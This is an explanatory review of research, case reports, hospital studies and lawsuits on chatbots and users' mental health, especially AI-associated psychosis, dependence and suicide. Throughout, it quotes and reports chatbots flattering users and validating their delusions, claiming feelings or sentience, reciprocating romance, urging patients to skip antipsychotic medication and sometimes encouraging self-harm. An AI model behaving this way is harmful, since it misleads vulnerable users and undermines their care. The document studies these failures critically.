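The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the release alone to explain it.

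The rise may also reflect a change in who left ratings. If 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are troubling and a better model eliminates 400 complaints about simple errors, 50 of the remaining 600 are troubling, and the share rises from 5% to 8.3%. The share also rose within high-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise. But vulnerable users may have become more likely to leave ratings, or more willing to confide in Claude.

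Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but much less often when they seemed to have acted against their own values. This suggests that people object to bad advice once they notice its consequences, which they may never notice if they still believe the advice. A company that trained a model directly on these ratings could therefore encourage the replies that mislead people most successfully. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, a preference model of the kind Anthropic uses in training neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies.

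### Transcripts from people with delusions

Rates for a whole product show little about how a conversation goes badly wrong over several months. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found these people through a survey advertised online and by word of mouth, the Human Line Project (a support organisation for people harmed by AI), and referrals from journalists. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study cannot show how often chatbot use leads to them.

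The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories. In a test sample, its labels matched the majority view of human raters about 78% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

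More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy, though the paper elsewhere gives the figure as over 80%. Both figures probably overstate the flattery, because one sign was summarising what the user had written to show understanding, which a good listener also does. A more worrying sign, attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas, appeared in 37.5% of messages. One chatbot told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs.

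Every participant expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to do the same within its next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. One user who began by writing fiction with a chatbot came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

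After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such claims may keep people talking, but users who are already absorbed and have plenty of time may also be more likely to raise these subjects. Moore and colleagues add that a model's safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

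The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and one participant died by suicide. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of 82 cases. The reported share of these cases in which they encouraged violent thoughts is a third in the paper's introduction but 17% in a later passage.

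These numbers are small and come from an unusual group, and a few participants may account for many of the messages. They still show that a chatbot can fail repeatedly when failure is most dangerous. Without logs from similar users who did not develop delusions, researchers cannot tell which chatbot behaviors are specific to these cases and which are common in all long conversations.

### Donated chats from companion users

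People who donate their chats for other reasons appear less troubled. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated after a survey about their relationships with chatbots. After excluding conversations that were only role-play, they found at least one sign of "emotional overreliance" in 63.2% of the rest and evidence of harm connected with the chatbot in 10.5%.

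The 63.2% includes a lot of ordinary behaviour. The most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. One user, for example, asked about its "life as a spy". The most frequent sign was users talking about their private lives. Stronger signs were rarer. Users depended on the chatbot for comfort in 16 of the 114 conversations and indicated that they didn't need to talk to other people in five. Researchers found users returning compulsively in only one.

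Most of the harm was negative emotions. One man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it responded by asking his name, which left him feeling unheard and heartbroken. Nguyen and colleagues found that signs of overreliance often appeared alongside harm, partly because their definitions count dependence on the chatbot towards both. Many of the records were too short to show how a relationship develops. Half of the 63 people whose chats had usable dates had donated a history covering no more than about two and a half hours.

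Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages with signs of overreliance. Emotional use seems to follow a similar pattern more widely. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presents research with the MIT Media Lab on emotional use across ChatGPT, alongside the trial by Fang and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that emotional conversations are uncommon overall but concentrated among a small number of users. Moore and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that such conversations make up 2.9% of those with Claude. An average across all users is therefore a poor guide to the people most likely to become dependent.

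### Public posts about dependence and loss

For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), Zhu, Coifman and Jin collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. They used language models to help identify 14 themes and assign each post to one. About 15% of posts in the published breakdown were mainly about addiction, dependence or chatbots replacing relationships, and another 13% were about relapse, recovery and support. Judging by the counts, these percentages are based on about 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected.

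One person described about a year of dependence during a period of isolation. It ended in guilt and shame after the chatbot wrote something the user found disgusting, which the user saw as a possible turning point. Such accounts show that some people feel addicted to chatbots and struggle to stop using them. The percentages don't measure how common this is, because one of the forums is for people with this problem.

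Results differ with the choice of forums. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, found by searching 51 Reddit forums on AI and general subjects. People mentioned unreliable output more than any other risk. The researchers started from the highest-ranking posts, so their results also depend on what other Reddit users found interesting.

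Some users grieve when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, in which users described losing a relationship and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Smaller changes can also upset users. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' own study complained that her companion no longer sent her the messages, flowers and poems it once had.

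Users can fear such a loss before it happens. Many people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied worried that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and some used rituals and coded messages to carry its personality from one conversation to the next. The researchers interpreted these worries as fuelling delusions about AI developers. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who wrote "memory files", with anniversary dates and a shared history, to preserve an AI partner.

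OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier after users complained about its tone, and has since retired GPT-4o, the model used in most of the delusion-log conversations where the model could be identified. Retiring a model can protect some users and distress others, because the warmth that encourages one person's delusion may comfort someone else. Users' posts can describe how losing a model feels, but they come mostly from the people who minded most. Grief is also weak evidence that a relationship was harmful, since people mourn relationships that were good for them too.

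### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Records of conversations can show what a chatbot wrote and, if the sample is representative, how often it wrote such things, but they seldom show whether its words caused harm. A man who tells a chatbot he is on a secret mission might have come to believe this without it, as people did when radio and television were new.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow this down in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 people, apparently the same ones. A language model classified 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The higher figure for chatbots does not show that they started the delusions, because many replies can elaborate on one idea from a user.

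The researchers therefore used the order of messages to test whether the chatbot's replies helped predict what the user wrote next, after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. The replies should not help if the chatbot only echoes the user. They did help, and a statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

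Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the larger of the two. The largest influence, on average, was the chatbot's on itself. Its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. This fits how language models work, since they base each reply on the conversation so far. If a user drops an idea for a moment, the chatbot may bring it back.

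These results support the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed, using real rather than simulated users. But Mehta and colleagues caution that something can predict a message without causing it. For example, a sleepless night could make someone both encourage the chatbot's wilder ideas and write more delusional messages an hour later. The labels were also imperfect, as about a third of the user messages that the language model marked as delusional were not delusional according to most human raters. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that endorsed their delusions would give clearer evidence of causation, but it would be unethical.

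Company records could provide better evidence without such an experiment. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. Records from before and after a model change would be especially useful, because users do not choose when it happens. If delusional messages from the same users became more common after the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and less common after OpenAI withdrew it, that would be stronger evidence of cause than the order of messages in 19 logs.

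## Case reports, hospital records and court cases

Psychosis is one of the most serious harms people attribute to chatbots. Case reports and hospital records can add to what chat logs show about it, because they often include a medical history and chat logs rarely do. Much of the public evidence about suicide comes from lawsuits.

### Where the idea of AI psychosis came from

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might strengthen delusions in vulnerable people (Augustin, 2025, *KI-assoziierte Psychose*). According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, his reasons were that the conversations feel realistic and that the technology is complex enough to leave room for paranoid explanations of how it works.

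This was a hypothesis, but users and especially their relatives then began writing to Østergaard about such cases, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. News outlets reported many more cases in 2025. Østergaard called on clinicians to publish documented cases, with their patients' consent.

"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, often through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations, and it can occur in several illnesses. Psychiatrists tell these illnesses apart by their symptoms, duration and likely cause, and no diagnostic manual lists one brought on by chatbots. Patients given the label also have different diagnoses. Of 28 in an American hospital study, seven had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder and eight had psychosis that their doctors had not yet classified.

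Hudon and Stip use the term only as a description. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because they don't know how the psychosis and the chatbot use are related, as one of them explains in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

### A woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), from the UCSF group, describes one of the first detailed cases to be published. "Ms A" was a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant. She had worked with language models and understood them well, so technical knowledge evidently did not protect her.

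After losing a lot of sleep while on call, Ms A began using GPT-4o. She asked it everyday questions, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy".

The chatbot warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

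Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions had gone by the time she went home a week later.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. Ms A went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5 and she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after she lost more sleep because of a flight, the delusions about her brother returned and she spent another three days in hospital.

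Sleep loss, stimulant use and heavy chatbot use preceded both episodes, so their effects cannot be separated by timing. The relapse is some evidence against blaming the chatbot, because Pierre and colleagues report that the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. But the patient had already formed the belief by then, so the relapse does not rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first episode.

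Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped the woman's first delusions to form. A chatbot can take up a delusional idea and develop it, unlike a television, which people with psychosis sometimes believe is sending them messages. An outside expert, the Columbia University neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla, told Live Science that the chatbot probably wasn't the only cause, which is compatible with Pierre and colleagues' conclusion.

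### A man who asked whether he was manic

Drugs are a more obvious explanation in a London case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in six nights. He became euphoric, believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and talked at length to GPT-4o to make sense of the drug experience.

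He later gave his doctors a transcript that starts after the drug use and ends while he was in the emergency department. When he asked whether he had "completed life", the chatbot replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it suggested that he might be "a prototype for what's next".

He also asked what mania was. The chatbot answered that people with mania usually lose insight into their condition, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". This may be the most troubling reply in the published extracts, because it presented his question as a sign that he was well, when asking it could have led him to accept help.

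Some of its advice was sensible. It told him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release a two-hour recording of his thoughts. He did not ask for flattery in the transcript, though he may have done so in another chat. He later tried the same prompt on a different model, which suggested he speak to a doctor.

The hospital prescribed the patient olanzapine, an antipsychotic. The chatbot's replies discouraged him from taking it, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he agreed to take the drug on the ward. The doctors also helped him sleep and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks, and at home he described what had happened as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". During a later stay in a private unit, he stopped taking olanzapine and still recovered.

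Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The chatbot's interference with his treatment is better documented, because the transcript contains the advice and he cited such advice as a reason for refusing the medicine.

### Other published cases

A chatbot can undermine treatment even when the psychosis clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media carried coded messages for him. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had barely improved and was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

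His doctors replaced the tablets with a long-acting injection. They also helped him use the chatbot less and rely more on an in-person support group. Over about three months he became less certain of his delusions. The injection alone could explain this improvement, and the missed doses could have harmed him whether or not Noah also strengthened his beliefs. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the account a "vignette" as well as a case, so it may be partly illustrative.

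A Danish case has fewer competing explanations. A student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the next weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market. ChatGPT's replies kept confirming this belief and urged him to hide his thoughts from people who did not understand him. He used no drugs, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night.

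He is sure that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. But he was also finishing his master's thesis while close relatives were seriously ill, and mania often first appears in young adults who have always seemed healthy.

Reviews can overstate the number of documented cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 clinical cases, but its list consists of publications, including opinion articles and a survey of 1,004 students. The actual case reports often involve risk factors other than AI use. One describes a 41-year-old man with a previous drug-induced psychosis who became paranoid after long, sleepless stretches of work with AI tools.

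### What two hospital systems found

Hospital records cover many more patients than case reports, though in far less detail. Østergaard's group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 people in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38.

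The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Notes that mentioned apparent harm became more common over time. Østergaard thinks this is partly because staff became more aware of chatbots. His group stresses that the study does not establish cause.

A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), looked specifically at psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 on 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, then read the notes to judge what part AI had played.

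They found 73 such patients. Seventeen had used AI for neutral purposes, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. The remaining 28, or 0.013% of all the mental health patients, had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to make their psychosis worse.

Bergson and colleagues sorted these 28 patients by the role the chatbot played, using four categories that Flathers and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet Digital Health*. One patient did not fit any of the categories.

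| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |

The categories overlap. Ms A's delusions were new, grew through a long exchange and came to include ChatGPT, so hers could arguably count as a catalyst, coauthor or object case. The absence of coauthor cases at Vanderbilt is weak evidence that there were none, because clinicians' notes rarely reproduce a conversation. A rater who had read the chat logs might have classified some of the 18 amplifier cases as coauthor cases.

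Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 whose AI use was neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Another possible reason is that clinicians ask more about recent habits when they first meet a patient.

People can be mentally unwell before their first episode of psychosis. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters put only three cases in the catalyst category, where they judged that a chatbot had set off symptoms in a healthy person, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients were not in that category.

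Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues point out that this coincides with the model's known sycophancy, but say their study cannot establish that sycophancy was the cause. Chatbot use was also growing over the same period, and clinicians were hearing more about the problem.

### Why the notes miss cases

A search of hospital records finds a case only if the person seeks care and tells a clinician about the chatbot, and the clinician records it in words that the search picks up. If half of the affected patients told a clinician, clinicians recorded half of those reports, and the search picked up half of those records, it would find one in eight of the cases among patients.

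In the Danish student's case, this chain broke in the emergency department, where he mentioned ChatGPT but nobody asked more about it. His psychiatrist read the full log only months later, after the student had seen a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. Østergaard thinks there are many more cases than the 38 in his own study.

Clinical notes can also overstate a chatbot's role, since a clinician who has read about AI psychosis may blame a chatbot without having seen the conversation. The Vanderbilt raters worked from such notes, using a clinically unvalidated rating system. Missed cases are probably a larger problem than wrongly attributed ones, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, but neither study can show how much larger.

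Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two figures cannot support each other because they measure different things. OpenAI's estimate covers everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, and it counts worrying messages whether or not the chatbot had made anyone worse. The Vanderbilt figure covers mental health patients over more than three years, including many who may never have used a chatbot, and counts only those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder that chatbot use seemed to aggravate.

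Converting the weekly share into a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people reappear. Among a million users, 0.07% is 700 people a week. Over a year, that could be anywhere from 700 people, if they were the same every week, to 36,400, if they were always different. The Danish figure, 38 of about 54,000, is also 0.07%, but it covers nearly three years of patients and includes problems such as eating disorders.

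### Lawsuits against Character.AI

Lawsuits have made public many cases that no medical journal has described. A complaint gives only one side's account, however, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote. It can show what a family believes happened and sometimes what a chatbot wrote, but its claims about what caused the harm are allegations until a court decides them.

The first widely known case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleged that her son died as a result of extensive and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

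Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbots' output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to his death.

Garcia's suit prompted others, including several over the deaths of minors. On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer in a court-supervised sale. Harrison Dupré quotes the company as saying it had taken "meaningful steps" to improve its business despite legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. A Chapter 11 filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, which could delay any remaining claims.

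### Lawsuits against OpenAI

The best-known suicide case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from people who could have helped. In its November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had misused the product, that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

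That month plaintiffs filed seven more suits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. More cases followed in 2026. In one, described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

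On 14 October 2026, Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents people suing technology companies, filed four more suits in San Francisco with other lawyers. In a statement about three of them, Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old and harmed other users' mental health. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the organisation had already helped bring a dozen cases. By then the California courts had combined many of these into one coordinated proceeding, which Tech Justice Law expected the new suits to join.

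Eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promoted its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging delusions and assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. A state might prove that the company made misleading claims about safety without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

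A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This defence may be harder to use in a suicide case if the user told ChatGPT what they intended to do.

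A court would decide whether a company is legally responsible for a harm, which is a narrower question than the medical one of what caused it. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and they can hold a company responsible even if the harm also had other causes. The evidence could still be valuable to researchers, because a court can order a company to hand over complete conversations and internal safety records.

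### Cause, aggravation or early symptom

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in the UCSF group, sees three possible links between chatbots and psychosis. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of the illness, it could trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it could worsen an illness that was already developing. He compares the first possibility to a patient taking a lot of showers when becoming manic, where the showers are a sign of the mania and not its cause.

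Some people will, by coincidence, become psychotic while using chatbots heavily. Studies in several countries suggest that roughly 25 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder each year, so a billion adult users would include about 250,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect.

The order of events can help to identify a cause, but the start of an illness is often hard to date. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages, beginning three months earlier, and some of the replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The timing alone would implicate the chatbot, but she also had a mild fever and had spent a week with cold symptoms, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion. These can be signs of a physical illness that affects the brain.

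Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction check whether the reaction fades when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it. The chatbot cases do not allow a clear test of this kind. Ms A's doctors changed her medication when she entered hospital, and the London man stopped taking recreational drugs and caught up on sleep as well as giving up ChatGPT. The Danish student's symptoms seemed to ease on the ward while he kept talking to ChatGPT, but he later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get discharged.

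Chatbot use is also a plausible early symptom of mania or psychosis. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas, and a chatbot is available to discuss them at any hour. Nagata and colleagues cite evidence that people at high risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways. The 19-year-old's heavy chatbot use began after his delusions did. The large share of first episodes at Vanderbilt fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that these patients are especially vulnerable to chatbots, because a new illness can lead someone to use a chatbot before anyone recognises the illness.

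But a symptom can also make an illness worse. A chatbot, unlike a shower, can tell a manic patient that he is right. GPT-4o told the London man that he was "not lost in delusion". Researchers have proposed a feedback loop between user and chatbot, partly observed in logs, that credibly explains how such replies could strengthen a belief. Lost sleep could add to the effect. If a person stays up all night to talk to a chatbot, sleep loss would be one of the ways the chatbot does harm rather than a rival explanation.

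The evidence that chatbots aggravate existing illness is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause new illness. Case reports contain replies that validated delusions and advice that undermined treatment, and the Vanderbilt raters classed patients as amplifier cases six times as often as catalyst cases. Only a few reports describe psychosis in people with no obvious earlier illness, and none can show that the person would otherwise have stayed well. UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether the conversations change before or after symptoms do.

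Many people who tell a chatbot that they want to die were suicidal before the conversation began, as OpenAI says Adam Raine was. If that is true, ChatGPT did not create his risk, but its replies could still have raised or lowered it. Similarly, a friend who encouraged someone to attempt suicide would still bear some blame even if the person was already in despair, and a friend who kept urging them to get help might have done some good even if they died.

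## Changes to models and products, and tests of whether they help

Companies have often changed their chatbots after cases like these. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* that Character.AI added suicide-prevention features after a lawsuit, Replika changed its emotional bonding features after users became distressed, and OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic after reports of psychosis. Some changes affect a chatbot's answers or manner, while others limit how long people talk or who can use the product. Companies and researchers have tested thousands of replies from the changed chatbots, but they have seldom measured whether users are better off.

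### Answers that are easier to doubt and check

A chatbot can state how sure it is, or decline to answer. Developers can encourage this by rewarding a model in training for admitting ignorance instead of guessing. Current models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know. When a chatbot expresses doubt about a particular claim, the user can see which claim to check. General warnings, such as a permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, have weak and mixed effects, perhaps because they lack this detail.

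Many chatbots that search the web also link to their sources. If links make claims quicker to check, they should reduce overreliance, because people rely on AI more when its work takes more effort to check, as Nguyen and colleagues note in summarising earlier experiments. But users still have to open the links and see whether the pages support the claims, and the links may reassure people who never open them.

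A product can also make users think before it gives them an answer. ChatGPT's study mode, for example, asks questions and offers hints. The best evidence that this approach helps comes from the trial in Turkish high schools, where a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints largely avoided the loss of learning caused by a standard chatbot. But that trial tested only the researchers' own tutor, on maths practice. Someone who wants a quick answer about a lease has less patience for hints and can usually switch the feature off.

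### A less flattering and less human manner

Developers can reduce flattery by changing what they reward in training. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* presents flattery and conversations about suicide and self-harm as the company's two main concerns for users' well-being. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, less flattery had only a small measured effect on users' satisfaction with their social contact.

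Developers can also train or instruct a model not to claim feelings or seek a relationship. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to colder versions of a chatbot became less attached to it, but their mental and social health was no better after four weeks. A colder manner therefore probably reduces attachment, though the trial was too small to show whether it also prevents rare and serious harm.

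Some companion apps remind users that they are talking to a machine, and some laws now require this, but many users already know it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, labelling the adviser as an AI did not weaken the flattery's effect on people's judgement. A reminder might do more for someone who believes a chatbot is conscious, unless the chatbot then claims to be conscious. The labelling experiment involved one short exchange, so it cannot show how repeated reminders affect someone who has confided in a companion for months.

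### Breaks, crisis referral and ending a conversation

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had added reminders to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. The results it published with these changes cover the quality of ChatGPT's replies but do not show whether users took a break, called a hotline or felt better the next day.

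Reminders to take a break could help, because lost sleep preceded several of the published cases of psychosis. But users can dismiss them, and someone who is becoming manic late at night may be especially likely to. A company could test reminders by showing them in a random half of long sessions and comparing how late people stayed up with and without them.

Crisis referral is harder to evaluate, because a tap on a hotline number does not show whether anyone answered or whether the person stayed safe. Counting referrals is a poor substitute for measuring those outcomes. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam Raine to seek help, his case suggests that a user may not accept help even when a chatbot keeps recommending it.

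Some Claude models can end a conversation, a feature that Anthropic introduced mainly for the models' possible welfare. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message. A real person would have lost contact with the chatbot when their condition was at its worst.

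### Age checks, parental controls and bans

Companies can ask users for their age, check an identity document or estimate age from how someone uses the product. OpenAI uses estimates to apply stricter settings to accounts that seem to belong to minors, and adults it misjudges can verify their age. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model applies the limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

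Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

These measures reach only some of the teenagers they are meant for. A 15-year-old can lie about their age, open a second account or use another app. Parents also can't supervise unless they know their child is using a chatbot, and McBain and colleagues found that most young people who ask a chatbot for emotional advice tell nobody. An alert could bring help to a teenager in danger, but some teenagers could confide somewhere else if they know an alert might be sent.

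No published trial appears to show that age checks, parental controls or bans improve teenagers' mental health. Researchers could use Character.AI's ban to test the effects of a ban, because it began on a fixed date and applied to 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds. They could compare how loneliness, sleep and chatbot use changed in the two groups after that date.

### Tests with a single message

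The simplest way to test a chatbot is to send it one message and grade the reply. In a study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis, such as paranoia, grandiosity or disorganised speech, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. They sent each message once to the free version of ChatGPT, to GPT-4o and to GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version. Clinicians rated each reply as appropriate, somewhat appropriate or inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it.

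All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages, but accounts of the study disagree about how much worse. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reports that the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages with the free version, and nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto. *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) gives figures of about 26 and eight.

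The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a large difference in odds can be a small difference in probability. The free version did badly on either account. If 10% of ordinary messages received a less than appropriate reply, 26 times the odds would mean that about 74% of psychotic messages to the free version did, and 43 times the odds would mean about 83%. For GPT-5 Auto, the two accounts would imply 47% and 50%.

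Amandeep Jutla, an author of the study, told Dolan that GPT-5 Auto did not differ statistically from GPT-4o, and that the only meaningful difference was between the free and paid versions of GPT-5. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT had 900 million users but only 50 million subscribers, so most people were using a free version, the kind that did worst. Jutla also thinks testing single messages may understate the problem, because many of the reported cases involved very long conversations.

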